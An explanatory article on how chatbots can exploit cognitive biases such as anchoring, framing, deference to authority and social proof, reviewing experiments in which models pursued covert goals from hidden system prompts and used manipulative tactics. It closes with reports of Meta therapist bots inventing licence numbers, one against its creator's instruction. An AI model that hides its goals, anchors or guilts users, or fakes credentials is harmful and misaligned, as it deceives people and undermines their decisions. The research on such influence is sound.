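# How chatbots use cognitive biases to steer people who know they are talking to a machine

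## What it means for a chatbot to exploit a cognitive bias

A chatbot is a computer program that converses in ordinary language. Most chatbots now run on large language models, which are trained on large amounts of text to produce fitting replies. People use them to shop, ask about symptoms, argue about politics and keep them company. A business that puts a chatbot on its website can give it standing instructions, called a system prompt, which users do not normally see. Those instructions may include an aim, such as selling a more expensive plan, keeping a customer from cancelling or changing a voter's mind. If the user does not know about the aim, it is a hidden goal. A chatbot can also acquire a hidden goal in training, without anyone having written it down.

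A chatbot can steer a user by giving good reasons or by exploiting predictable errors in human judgement, which psychologists have catalogued since the 1970s and salespeople knew about long before. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024), a paper largely from Google DeepMind, gives three reasons to treat a chatbot's use of these errors as a new kind of risk: the system can adjust its approach after every reply, long conversations leave room for influence in steps too small to notice, and no human reviews most exchanges between these systems and their users.

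### Shortcuts and biases

A heuristic is a mental shortcut that gives a quick answer without a full look at the evidence. *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) describes three. People judge whether something belongs to a class by how closely it resembles a typical member. They judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. And they estimate a number by starting from one they already have and adjusting it. These shortcuts take little effort and are "usually effective", but the errors they produce are systematic.

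Tversky and Kahneman compare judging probability to judging distance by eye. People judge distance partly by sharpness, because distant things tend to look blurred. This rule is useful, but it consistently makes people overestimate distances in fog and underestimate them on very clear days.

A cognitive bias is a systematic, predictable departure of judgement from what the available evidence, or the person's own goals, would support. Unlike random mistakes, these errors can be anticipated and exploited by another party. In a conversation, that party also chooses the cues it presents. A professional title, for example, is decent evidence of knowledge as long as titles are hard to get, but a chatbot can generate one without effort.

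Exploiting a cognitive bias means choosing what to say because it triggers a bias that serves the speaker's goal, whether or not it gives the listener a good reason. Triggering a mental shortcut is not in itself an abuse. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, points out that people accept most testimony at face value if the source seems credible, and that relying on recognition is rational when it correlates with what they want to know.

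The best-known list of such triggers comes from the psychologist Robert Cialdini. Cialdini drew it up by participant observation of the techniques that marketers, fundraisers and salespeople learn and use. It had six entries at first. Influence at Work's *The Science of Persuasion*, a page on his own site, now gives seven:

- reciprocity: people return favours
- scarcity: people want what is running out
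- authority: people defer to experts
- consistency: people stick to what they have already said or done
- liking: people say yes to those they like
- social proof: people do what others do
- unity: people say yes to those they count as their own

These are patterns in when people agree to requests, and not all of them are biases in the strict sense. Deferring to a doctor about a rash is sensible. Returning a favour is a social norm, and mostly a decent one, but it becomes an error of judgement when a free sample gets someone to buy something they do not want.

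### Kinds of influence

El-Sayed and colleagues divide influence into coercion, exploitation (taking unjust advantage of someone's circumstances) and persuasion, which can be rational or manipulative. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, builds on that scheme and also treats nudging as a separate category. The table applies the terms to an invented case, a gym's chatbot that tries to sell yearly memberships.

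| Form of influence | How it works | What the gym's chatbot does |
|---|---|---|
| Rational persuasion | Gives relevant facts and sound reasons that the listener can examine | Compares the yearly price with what the user paid month by month |
| Manipulation | Gets around or weakens the listener's reasoning | Suggests that people who hesitate do not care about their families |
| Deception | Plants a false belief; a special case of manipulation | Invents a discount that ends tonight |
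| Coercion | Leaves no acceptable alternative | Threatens to send the user's health records to an employer |
| Nudging | Rearranges the options without removing any | Lists the yearly plan first, with the box already ticked |

El-Sayed and colleagues' full definition of manipulation has three parts. The output must be likely to shape, reinforce or change what users believe, prefer or do. It must work by exploiting cognitive biases and heuristics or by misrepresenting information. And it must do so in ways likely to subvert or degrade the autonomy, quality or integrity of the user's decision. The third part matters most, since without it a friendly greeting might qualify. The definition doesn't require intention or secrecy, although the paper also quotes an older one that requires both.

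Akbulut and colleagues add that rational persuasion must rest on transparent goals. By their account, a chatbot that hides its goal but gives the user only accurate, relevant reasons is not persuading rationally, but it is not obviously manipulating either. Real conversations can also mix rational persuasion with manipulation, as in El-Sayed and colleagues' example of a fitness coach who cites solid evidence for exercise and shames the client's body in the same session.

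Both papers separate two kinds of harm. Process harm is damage to a person's ability to decide for themselves, and on this view manipulation always causes some, even when things turn out well. Outcome harm is what follows from the decision, such as lost money or a ruined friendship. Either can occur without the other. For example, outcome harm occurs without process harm if an AI system uses good arguments to persuade someone to eat more healthily and the person then develops an eating disorder.

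Nudging is the hardest case to classify. The term comes from Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who recommend arranging options to steer people towards better choices. Some arrangement is unavoidable, since a chatbot that compares two plans has to mention one first, and some defenders of nudges infer that picking the order on purpose is not manipulative. Robert Noggle has a good reply in *The Ethics of Manipulation*, his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry (2018, revised March 2026). Passengers on a packed subway train can't avoid bumping into each other, but this does not excuse a man who uses the crush to shove a rival for his job out of the door. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) sort nudges by whether they are hidden and whether they exploit a weakness or correct it. On their account, a nutrition label is not manipulative but putting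 the salad at eye level plausibly is, though they allow that the benefit may justify it.

### Whether manipulation has to be hidden

The October 2026 paper *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* describes manipulation as "often" covert, which leaves open the disputed question of whether manipulation must be hidden. The answer matters a lot for people who know they are talking to a machine. If manipulation is hidden by definition, a chatbot cannot manipulate someone who sees everything it is doing.

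Susser and colleagues defend the strict view, on which manipulating people means intentionally and covertly influencing their decisions by targeting and exploiting their weaknesses as decision-makers. An influence is covert if the target is unaware of it and could not easily become aware of it. Susser and colleagues argue that people are influenced all day but mostly do not feel controlled by someone else, because they can notice an influence, allow for it and then decide. Once people know of an attempt to manipulate them, they take it into account along with everything else, so an open guilt trip is, on this view, a failed attempt at manipulation.

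The view clearly separates manipulation from rational persuasion and coercion, which both happen in the open. But Klenk (2022), in *(Online) Manipulation*, collects cases that it gets wrong. In one, which he takes from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, a father keeps telling his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes to New York. He hides nothing, but she feels guilty and cancels the trip. In another, a marketing expert nearing thirty sees more and more baby products in her feed. She knows exactly how the targeting works and who profits, but she still starts to doubt her decision not to have children.

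Klenk also gives an argument that does not depend on intuitions about cases. If manipulation must be hidden, then a sneaky car salesman does not manipulate a customer who sees through him, even though he does exactly what he would have done anyway. Whether someone manipulates would depend on how alert the victim is. The practical consequence is worse, because the obvious remedy would be to train people to spot tricks and leave alone those who play them. One could instead define manipulation as *attempted* hidden influence, but Susser and colleagues have ruled that out.

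Philosophers disagree about what makes an influence manipulative, if not secrecy. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Noggle sorts the rival theories into three rough families, which treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure. Each has trouble with ordinary examples. The trickery view leaves out nagging and peer pressure, which deceive nobody. The view that manipulation bypasses reason has trouble with an appeal to imagine yourself in another person's shoes, which works partly on feeling but which few would call manipulative. Noggle's own proposal, the Mistake Account, is that a manipulator works by getting the target to make a mistake. The mistake may be a faulty state of mind, such as a false belief or disproportionate guilt, or a choice against the target's own better judgement, as when someone gives in to nagging. He concedes that it remains to be seen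 whether the second part of the account will convince people.

Klenk looks at the manipulator instead. He defines manipulation as careless influence, in which the manipulator wants a certain effect and does not care whether the method shows the target any reason for it. In the 2024 article, Klenk explains why this definition is useful for chatbots. Theories that require an intention to trick are hard to apply to software that may have no intentions, but software can be careless in Klenk's sense because of how it functions. For example, a shop that lets software test page designs and automatically keep whichever sells best may end up with a manipulative page that nobody meant to make. The definition is broad, however. Telling a joke to cheer up a friend would seem to count, and so does much of what parents do with small children. Klenk accepts that parents often manipulate in this sense, but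 he treats "manipulation" as a neutral word and holds that a separate argument is needed to show that manipulation is wrong.

Part of the disagreement is about what has to be hidden. Klenk asks whether it is the outcome the speaker wants, the psychological mechanism, or how the message came about. Identity disclosure, which labels the other party as an AI, reveals only the last of these. Without intent disclosure, the user may still not know what the operator instructed the AI to make them believe or do. They may know the goal but fail to recognise a tactic when it is used, which is a gap in what psychologists call persuasion knowledge. They may even recognise the tactic but not notice how far it has moved them. So a clearly labelled chatbot can manipulate its users even by the strict standard of Susser and colleagues. If Klenk or Noggle is right, it can also manipulate a user who knows the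 goal, the tactic and its effect on them.

### Three test cases

Suppose a phone company's chatbot makes only true statements about a contract but leaves out the price rise in month seven. El-Sayed and colleagues list cherry-picking among the ways a system can alter the setting of a choice, which they regard as manipulative when it exploits biases to conceal the most relevant facts. The omission may also be deception, which they define, borrowing from earlier work, as systematically inducing false beliefs for some purpose other than truth. A customer who comes away thinking the price is fixed has a false belief, even though every statement was accurate. It would be hard to object if the chatbot had left out the range of colours instead, so the case depends on how important the missing fact is, and checking the individual statements would never reveal that. Knowing that sales talk is one-sided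 helps the customer only a little, because nobody can correct for a particular fact they have never heard.

The second case is close to one in Klenk. A health assistant looks through a user's purchases and produces the message "You should be ashamed of yourself for ordering that meal." The message is meant to help the user, who may well eat better afterwards. Akbulut and colleagues count appeals to guilt as manipulative cues, so by their standard there is process harm even if the user's diet improves. For Susser and colleagues, it depends on whether the user sees what the message is for, and most would. On a trickery theory, it depends on whether the shame is deserved, and one takeaway dinner hardly warrants any. The good intention does not settle whether the message is wrong. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Noggle observes that most people find it implausible that manipulation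 could be wrong only when it harms its target, which is why people still argue about well-meant nudges. The message does seem manipulative, because it shames the user and not because of its topic. A plain note about salt would have served the same purpose.

In the third case, a chatbot on a used-car site tells the buyer at the outset that its first price will be high, and then names one. That price is an anchor, a first number that pulls later estimates towards itself. The chatbot hides neither its goal nor its method, so on the strict view this looks like honest haggling, and many buyers would call it that. But the strict view assumes that people can allow for an influence they know about. If the high price still raises the buyer's idea of a fair price without the buyer noticing, the influence is hidden despite the warning. The third part of El-Sayed and colleagues' definition also depends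 on whether the warning works, because a warning that worked would leave the buyer's decision intact. Only an experiment can show whether it does.

### How researchers measure influence

Someone who rates a policy at 40 out of 100 and ten minutes later at 46 may have responded to a chatbot, thought it over, or clicked a little further to the right. Experimenters therefore randomly assign people either to talk to the chatbot or to join a control group that does not. In a large sample, the groups then differ, on average, only in how the experimenters treated them. If the chatbot group's average rating rises by nine points and the control group's by three, the estimated effect of the chatbot is six points.

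Akbulut and colleagues' study design is a useful model because it measures decisions as well as opinions. They ran nine studies on public policy, investment and health supplements with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, using Google's model Gemini 3 Pro. Participants first gave a rating from 0 to 100. One group then talked to a model whose system prompt contained a covert goal and instructions to use specific manipulative tactics. A second group talked to a model that had a covert goal but no instructions to use such tactics, and was instructed not to deceive or invent misinformation. A control group turned over cards with written arguments. Everyone then gave a second rating and faced decisions that appeared to have real consequences. In the American policy studies, for example, they could donate some or all of a $3 bonus to a campaigning organisation that the researchers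 had made up.

The cards were also one-sided, so the comparison shows what a conversation adds to slanted text, not how manipulation compares with balanced information. The researchers sorted changes of belief into two types. People who began on the chatbot's side could strengthen their belief, while those who began on the other side could flip by crossing the midpoint of 50. A move from 49 to 51 therefore counted as a flip, but a move from 10 to 45 did not.

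They report these outcomes as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the number of people it happens to divided by the number it doesn't happen to. Suppose, with invented figures, that 30 of 100 people flip in the control group and 45 of 100 in the chatbot group. The odds are 30/70, or about 0.43, in the control group and 45/55, or about 0.82, in the chatbot group. The odds ratio is 0.82 divided by 0.43, or about 1.9. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference between the groups. People in the chatbot group were 1.5 times as likely to flip (45 per cent against 30 per cent), not 1.9 times as likely, which is an easy way to misread the odds ratio.

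All this concerns efficacy, which is how much people's beliefs or actions change compared with a control group. Akbulut and colleagues use propensity, which is how often the system uses manipulative tactics, as a proxy for process harm. They had another language model read the policy conversations and flag eight cues: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, maligning other groups, making users doubt their surroundings, making them doubt their own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency or scarcity. They checked its judgments against human ratings. Anchoring, flattery, cherry-picking and fake expertise are in the longer catalogue by El-Sayed and colleagues but not among the eight, so a chatbot with a low score could still be using them. The wording of a message also may not show whether it is manipulative. Klenk gives the example "you promised to give it to me!", which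 can be part of a guilt trip or an innocent conversation.

How often a chatbot attempts manipulation and how much it influences people need separate measures. A chatbot may attempt manipulation constantly and influence no one, and in the Google DeepMind studies the frequency of manipulative cues did not reliably predict success. A large effect does not prove manipulation either, because good arguments also change minds. Akbulut and colleagues call their measure "persuasive" efficacy for this reason.

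Many papers with "cognitive bias" and "language model" in their titles deal with a different subject, the biases of the models themselves. Researchers ask a model the kind of question psychologists ask human volunteers, and check whether an irrelevant number or a change of wording shifts the answer. The results help in deciding how far to trust a model's judgement, but they do not show whether the model can shift a person's. The two subjects are easily confused when researchers save money by having a second model play the user. Akbulut and colleagues generated such conversations as well as holding ones with human participants, and found more manipulative cues in the simulated ones, which they think is probably because simulated participants do not behave like real ones. An experiment in which a model plays the customer measures, at best, how easily that model is influenced.

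## Anchoring and framing

The high first price in the used-car example relies on anchoring, the tendency to give an estimate too close to a number one has just considered, even an irrelevant one. Tversky and Kahneman demonstrated this with a wheel of fortune in *Judgment under Uncertainty*. They asked volunteers whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below the number that came up, and then asked them to estimate the percentage. People who saw a 10 guessed 25 per cent, and people who saw a 65 guessed 45 per cent (Lipp, Smolinski and Kesting, *Beyond the First Offer*, 2023).

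Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Twin-2K-500*, reproduced the anchoring effect with 2,058 American adults, using the United Nations question and another about the height of the tallest redwood tree.

### Adjustment and selective recall

In the redwood version of the *Anchoring* questions, one group judged whether the world's tallest redwood is more or less than 1,000 feet tall, and the other group judged whether it is more or less than 85 feet. Everyone then wrote down an estimate of its height.

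Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people start from the anchor and adjust, but stop too soon. Someone who starts at 1,000 feet thinks that is far too tall and works down to the first height that seems possible, while someone who starts at 85 feet works up in the same way. They stop at opposite ends of the range they find believable, so their answers differ even if they know the same amount about trees.

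Fritz Strack and Thomas Mussweiler proposed a different mechanism, called selective accessibility, which Lipp and colleagues describe as the predominant view. To decide whether a redwood could be 1,000 feet tall, people search their memory for evidence that it could, such as pictures of cars driving through the trunks. That evidence is then the easiest to recall when they estimate the height, so their estimate goes up. Even people who reject the anchor can still reason from this one-sided evidence.

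More effort should help if people merely stop adjusting away from the anchor too early, but if the anchor has already biased what they remember, the extra effort goes into reasoning from biased evidence. A chatbot could add to this bias by saying "$1,400 is typical for this repair" and then giving reasons why such repairs are expensive.

Neither account is complete. *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* (2018) reports that participants were less likely to adjust by at least 6 units when the maximum allowed was 6 than when it was 15. People seem to avoid adjustments that feel extreme, whatever their actual size. Both older accounts also assume that people first compare the anchor with the answer, but *A New Look at Anchoring Effects* (Wilson, Houston and colleagues, 1996) showed that anchoring can occur without this comparison. Students drew a slip of paper that always had the number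 1,930 on it. Some compared that number only with the number of doctors in the local phone book, then guessed how many countries belong to the United Nations. The irrelevant number still raised their guesses, except among students who knew the subject well.

### The anchoring index

To compare the pull of different anchors, researchers need a common scale. Jacowitz and Kahneman (1995), in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, first had a separate group estimate each quantity without any anchor. They then set the low anchor at the 15th percentile of those estimates and the high one at the 85th, so that both were numbers some people would have given unprompted. Their anchoring index is

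(estimate after high anchor − estimate after low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

An index of 0 means the anchor made no difference, and an index of 1 means the estimates differed as much as the anchors did. For the wheel of fortune, the index is (45 − 25) / (65 − 10), or 20/55, which is about 0.36, so each extra point on the wheel raised the guess by roughly a third of a point. The redwood anchors are 915 feet apart, so the same index would put the two groups' estimates about 330 feet apart, nearly the height of the tree.

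The index depends on the choice of anchors. If the high redwood anchor were 10,000 feet, the denominator would be much larger but the estimates might hardly change, so the index would shrink even though people were no more careful. This is one reason to take the anchors from real estimates.

### How a chatbot supplies the number

Suppose someone with no figure in mind asks a bike shop's chatbot what an old bicycle is worth. The shop would like to buy the bicycle, and when its chatbot replies "$180", the user has that figure in mind. A charity's chatbot can ask whether the user would like to give more or less than $50, which reproduces the laboratory procedure almost word for word. A builder's chatbot can mention a "typical" price, and a general assistant can open its reply with an estimate of a project's cost before the user has worked out their own.

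An irrelevant number influences people only if they pay enough attention to it. In one of Wilson and colleagues' experiments, students copied out a page of figures for what they thought was a handwriting study, and the figures did not affect their answers in a later health survey. When a chatbot answers a user's question with a number, the user naturally pays enough attention to it.

In haggling, the first offer also acts as an anchor. Many studies have found that it predicts the final price. In an online experiment with 212 people, Lipp and colleagues found that the counteroffer predicted it too, though less strongly. A user who counters with an ambitious number can therefore expect to get a somewhat better price. A very extreme first offer is risky, because the other side may conclude that no deal is possible and leave.

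### Experiments in which a computer made the offer

There is little direct evidence on how anchors set by AI affect people. Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026) note in *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* that few experiments have studied people bargaining with agents built on language models, let alone the effect of the opening offer.

The closest test, in *Can a Negotiator Build a Tough Impression Without Chatting?* (Liu, Vahidov and Saade, 2023), used simpler software that exchanged offers without conversation. Business-school students bought a laptop from automated sellers, negotiating over price, memory and other features. Some sellers opened with the offer that was best for themselves, and others with one worth 80 per cent as much to them. The higher opening got sellers a better deal on average. On a scale where 1 is the seller's ideal deal, the gain was largest, at 0.144, when the seller's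 profile picture showed a robot. With no picture, the gain was 0.038, too small to distinguish from chance.

This result is inconclusive evidence that people defer to a machine's number. Each seller followed a preset curve that fixed both its next offer and the worst offer it would accept at that moment. The curve started higher for sellers that opened high, so they also held out for more during the session. Some of their gain may come from holding out and not from any change in the buyer's idea of a fair price. Fewer than fifty buyers faced the robot, and the researchers dropped 279 of the 640 students who finished the task for leaving questions blank.

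Shen and Jin (2024), as summarised by Fu and colleagues, found that people in imagined consumer negotiations stayed closer to an algorithm's offer than to a person's, because they thought the algorithm's offer was more accurate and better informed. This suggests that knowing a machine made the offer strengthens the anchor.

Fu and colleagues' own experiment used a current type of system but did not vary an anchor. Participants split 100 points over ten rounds with either another person or a GPT-based agent. They offered less to the agent than to people but were about equally willing to accept an unfair offer from either. They became more willing to accept the agent's unfair offers when its earnings might go to another participant. A commercial chatbot always bargains for someone, so a business could presumably gain by mentioning the people behind its chatbot.

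### Simulated buyers

Experiments in which language models play both sides are more common. Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, ran 322 negotiations per condition over second-hand goods. They told the seller model to open above its target price, and in one condition they told the buyer model about this tactic. They scored the results on a scale where 0 was the seller's lowest acceptable price and 1 was its target. With GPT-4o on both sides, the seller's average score rose from 0.61 without the instruction to 0.98 with it, and fell only to 0.92 when the buyer knew about the tactic. With Llama 3, the figures were 0.15, 0.78 and 0.59. Buyer models that reasoned at length before replying were less susceptible to the tactic.

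The pattern resembles what happens with people, but it was found in models from 2024. Toubia and colleagues show how using models as stand-ins for people can mislead. They built a "digital twin" of each participant by giving a language model the person's answers to hundreds of other questions. The twins reproduced the anchoring effect on the redwood question. On the United Nations question, 98.8 per cent of the twins gave the correct number of African members, 54, which most of the participants didn't know, and the effect vanished.

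### When people know about the anchor

The best test of the used-car buyer's warning is an experiment by Wilson and colleagues with 408 students who had little idea how many doctors practised in their town. Most of them copied a high identification number, said whether it was more or less than the number of doctors in the phone book, and then estimated the number of doctors. The researchers told several groups that a number in a person's head can affect later answers, and asked them to avoid this. The warnings differed in content and timing.

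| What the students got | Average estimate of doctors |
|---|---|
| No anchor | 219 |
| Anchor, estimate made before any warning | 745 |
| Anchor, after a warning that high numbers raise estimates | 487 |
| Anchor, after a warning that the ID number itself might do this | 539 |
| The same warning, given just after they copied the number | 501 |
| Anchor, after a false warning that high numbers lower estimates | 641 |

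Every group with an anchor gave significantly higher estimates than the group without one. People tried to correct for the anchor. Those who believed that high numbers lower estimates gave higher estimates than those who had heard the truth, and students who had already given estimates, averaging 745, lowered them after reading the warning. But they did not correct enough, and taken at face value, the accurate warnings removed only between two fifths and a half of the anchor's effect. Even that may be too high, because a few very large guesses can distort such averages and the differences between the anchored groups were not statistically significant.

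The warnings persuaded students that anchors affect people in general, but were much less successful in persuading them that an anchor had affected their own answers. Those who reported no effect still gave an average of 365, well above 219. The researchers' explanation is that people cannot observe the process and so do not know how much to subtract. Knowing the size of a bias is one of several conditions for correcting it. In a smaller experiment with 58 students, offering a prize for the most accurate answer did not reduce the effect, though students playing for the prize thought themselves less susceptible than others.

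This suggests that if the chatbot told the car buyer about its tactic, it would at best weaken the anchor, and the anchor's remaining influence would be hidden even by Susser and colleagues' strict standard.

A salary experiment comes closer to ordinary bargaining. A precise first offer, such as $39,982, tends to draw a lower counteroffer than a round $40,000, perhaps because it looks carefully calculated. Thorsteinson (2021), in *Knowledge of Precise Offers as a Negotiating Tactic*, found that recognising the tactic does not reduce this effect. In the first of three studies, 292 people imagined getting a job offer. They asked for $46,416 on average after the round offer and $43,800 after the precise one. A third group, also given the precise offer, read that some companies use overly precise offers to keep counteroffers down, and that they suspected this company of doing so. This group asked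 for $43,372 on average, no more than the group that received the precise offer without this information.

Of the people given a hint that the precise offer was a tactic, 57 per cent said they would negotiate, against 40 per cent of those who got the precise offer without the hint. The hint made people more willing to negotiate but did not make them ask for more. In a second study, Thorsteinson removed most of the doubt by having participants imagine that a friend inside the company had confirmed the tactic, and precise offers still drew smaller counteroffers. These were all imagined scenarios, and real money may matter. *Reference Dependent Prices* (Kimbrough, Porter and Schneider, 2020) found that the advantage of precise offers was not robust with monetary incentives.

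It is unclear whether a chatbot's precise numbers would influence people as much as a person's. In a 2013 experiment described by Thorsteinson, Zhang and Schwarz found that precision mattered when a retailer had set the price but not when a computer had generated it, perhaps because people read precision as a sign of what the speaker knows. But that wouldn't explain why Kimbrough and colleagues found the effect even with offers produced by a random device. Expertise seems to be a better defence than suspicion. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *$384,961.42 for a House?*, amateurs take a very precise bid as a sign of competence, while experts take it as a sign of incompetence. However, the experts were more forgiving when the bidder gave a rationale, and a chatbot can produce a rationale for any number.

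### When it is reasonable to follow the number

Anchors in real life often have some value as evidence, unlike most of those discussed so far. Wilson and colleagues describe an experiment by Northcraft and Neale in which estate agents valued a house higher when its listing price was higher. Since sellers usually base listing prices on some appraisal, the agents had a reason to take the price into account.

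The anchoring index cannot separate this kind of learning from bias. Suppose a person whose own guess is *g* hears a number *n* and settles on *wn* + (1 − *w*)*g*, where *w* is the weight they give to the number. If two groups start with the same average guess and hear different numbers, their average estimates will differ by *w* times the distance between the numbers, so the index equals *w*. The right weight for a number from a wheel of fortune is 0, so 0.36 is an error. For a carefully tested AI estimate of something the user knows nothing about, 0.36 could be far too low. Researchers studying reliance on AI estimates therefore have to establish how accurate the estimates were before they can call people biased for following them.

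The speaker's interest also affects how informative a number is. If the bike shop's chatbot would quote $180 when buying the bicycle and $300 when selling it, the quote reflects the shop's interest more than the bicycle's value. One might expect people to discount a number once they know that its source gains by misleading them.

de Haan and Linde (2022), in *Adversarial anchoring in bargaining*, tested this with real payments at Maastricht University. A producer had to name a price for a good, but first had to say whether it would be above or below a certain number. In one version a computer drew the number at random. In others a person chose it who would earn more if the price was low, and the producer knew this. With the random number, an extra point raised the asking price by about a fifth of a point. The pull was no weaker when the number came from the interested party. Nor was it reliably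 stronger when that person had private information about the good's resale value, so the producers do not seem to have treated the number as a clue. With only about thirty producers in each version, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference.

The people who chose the numbers did not earn more by doing so. De Haan and Linde think most of them did not realise what they could gain by anchoring the producer. A company that runs a chatbot can find out how much it could gain from anchoring by trying different opening numbers on thousands of customers.

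### Framing

Framing changes people's choices by presenting the same facts or options in different words. In Tversky and Kahneman's classic problem, a disease threatens 600 people. One programme will certainly save 200, and the other has a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and otherwise saves nobody. Most people prefer the certain programme. When the same programme is described as one under which 400 people will die, most prefer the gamble. Toubia and colleagues found the same result among their participants.

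Framing effects also occur when a chatbot presents the choice, but not reliably. In *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (Pilli and Nallur, 2026), 548 people made choices in a chat with a bot that ran on GPT-4o mini. Half had first answered easy yes-or-no questions, on pop music for example. The other half had to compare performers and remember the details. The bot described these performers' fees and numbers of shows relative to one another. The researchers measured framing effects with Cohen's *h*, which compares two proportions. An *h* of 0.2 usually counts as small and 0.8 as large.

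A classic gain-or-loss problem produced an effect of 0.21 after the easy chat, which was not statistically significant, and 0.73 after the demanding one. Reminding people about sustainability before they chose between a car and public transport had an effect of 0.23 after the easy chat and 0.57 after the demanding one, though such a reminder is framing only in a looser sense because it adds a consideration. Giving the distance to a restaurant in minutes instead of miles made no significant difference after either chat. A company might therefore make a well-chosen phrase more effective by placing it at the end of a long and tiring exchange, and users would have little reason to connect the phrase's effect with the exchange before it.

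Framing can also be unintentional. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* describes a study that Abeer Alessa and colleagues presented in December 2025. They tested six language models, most of them small and all now dated, and found that the models' summaries changed the sentiment of the original reviews in 26.5 per cent of cases. They then chose extreme changes, such as from negative to positive, for products such as headsets, headlamps and radios, and had 70 people read either the original reviews or the summaries. Readers of the summaries said they would buy the product in 84 per cent of cases, compared with 52 per cent for readers of the originals.

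The university's announcement describes this result as customers being "32% more likely" to buy. The difference is actually 32 percentage points, so people who read the summaries were about 1.6 times as likely to say yes. But the researchers had selected these summaries for their distortion, so the average effect of reading an AI summary must be smaller. Participants also only stated an intention to buy and didn't spend any money. Some of the effect may come from complaints that the summaries left out rather than from their wording.

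The tilt came from how the models summarise, not from any instruction to sell headsets. A shop that published the summaries would profit from the tilt without planning to, which is close to what Klenk means by careless influence. The tilt is also hard to remove. Alessa and colleagues tried 18 ways of correcting the models. Some worked for a particular model or task, but none worked for every model and task, and some made the models less reliable in other respects.

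## Authority and social proof

Anchors and frames are part of a message, but people also judge a message by who it comes from and how many others agree with it. A chatbot can easily add an appeal to expert authority or popular opinion.

Deference to authority is the tendency to believe a claim or follow an instruction because of its source's standing. It is often sensible, as with a doctor's opinion on a rash, but it becomes a bias when people respond to signs of expertise, such as a title, a confident tone, technical wording or a list of references, whether or not the source has that expertise.

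Signs of expertise usually accompany real expertise, but an experimenter can separate them by varying how accurate a source is. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people answer 30 hard two-choice questions, many of them about physics or probability. Participants then discussed five of the questions with a language model and could change their answers. Depending on the participant, the model argued for the correct answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations.

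Some participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, and they learned to tell good models from bad ones. A model that had been right persuaded them 67 per cent of the time, and one that had been wrong 21 per cent. Without this feedback, people followed the always-wrong model 48 per cent of the time and the always-right one 38 per cent. Reliance was high from the start and fell only when people saw the model fail, so they treated it as an authority before they had evidence that it was reliable. Outside a laboratory, someone who asks a chatbot about a contract or a rash may not learn the right answer for months.

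### How much the signs matter

Confident wording is the easiest sign of authority for a chatbot to produce. *Critical or Compliant?*, a 2025 paper on how models explain their reasoning, cites earlier work showing that phrases such as "without doubt" raise trust even in wrong answers, while hedges such as "might" lower it. *Beyond Predictions* (2025) compared participants who saw only an AI's decision with participants who also saw an account of its confidence. The second group was more likely to follow wrong advice when the AI was overconfident, and less likely to when its confidence was well calibrated.

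*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), summarising the experiments, reports that access to sources may help people spot a wrong answer, but citations can also raise trust when the sources barely support the claim. The effect presumably depends on whether people open the sources.

These effects tend to be small. Researchers often express them as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two group averages in standard deviations, where 0.2 is small. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), people trusted chatbot answers most when they came with a verbal confidence label, followed by a source label. Both labels raised trust more than a confidence percentage did, with *d* values of 0.13 and 0.16. Whether the answer was correct made a difference of only 0.08. Once people learned which answers were correct, the labels' effects largely disappeared.

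Technical wording seems to work partly by matching what people expect of a professional. In *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict* (2026), people in urban India compared transcripts from two medical bots. One participant thought Max, the less accurate bot, sounded more like a doctor because it prescribed something with "a big medicine name". Others took the more accurate bot's advice to rest as a failure to treat them. However, only 54 per cent preferred Max, which is not significantly more than half.

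### Where a chatbot's authority comes from

A chatbot can claim a credential, or its operator can present it as an expert. Presenting it as an expert may bring only a modest gain. In *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026), readers rated expert-style advice above AI-style advice on nine of ten measures, but the advantage was 0.20 standard deviations for how knowledgeable the source seemed and 0.23 for willingness to rely on it. The readers rated the advice but did not invest any money.

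Users can also give a chatbot authority by assuming that machines are objective, and this assumption is hard to change. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), a study of 2,610 people, a warning that the AI was sycophantic lowered the AI's perceived objectivity by only 0.11 standard deviations.

People may defer to a chatbot without realising it. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) reports an experiment in which people received identical moral advice, attributed either to ChatGPT or to a moral advisor. Among those who followed advice that came with an argument, ChatGPT received lower ratings than the advisor for moral authority (2.79 against 3.19 on a scale from 0 to 6), but its advice received higher ratings for plausibility (4.31 against 3.79). They may have followed the advice because it came from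 ChatGPT and then credited the argument. If so, asking users whether they regard a chatbot as an authority will understate its influence.

### Therapists with invented licences

In April 2025, 404 Media's *Instagram's AI Chatbots Lie About Being Licensed Therapists* reported that therapist chatbots claimed false authority by making up licence numbers, practices and degrees when the reporter pressed them for credentials. The bots came from AI Studio, a Meta tool that lets users create chatbot characters. A writer for eWeek needed to enter only the word "Therapist" for the tool to produce a smiling middle-aged woman called "Mindful Maven".

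In a letter dated June 6, 2025, four Democratic senators then urged Meta to investigate and limit what they called "blatant deception". 404 Media's *Senators Demand Meta Answer For AI Chatbots Posing as Licensed Therapists* made the letter public. Consumer and digital rights groups also complained to the US Federal Trade Commission about Meta and Character.AI, a company that offers chatbot characters. Slashdot's *AI Therapy Bots Are Conducting 'Illegal Behavior', Digital Rights Organizations Say*, an extract from 404 Media's coverage, describes a bot that the complainants had made and instructed not to say it was licensed. The bot still claimed to have a licence in North Carolina and to be working on one for Florida, and it gave a fake licence number when asked.
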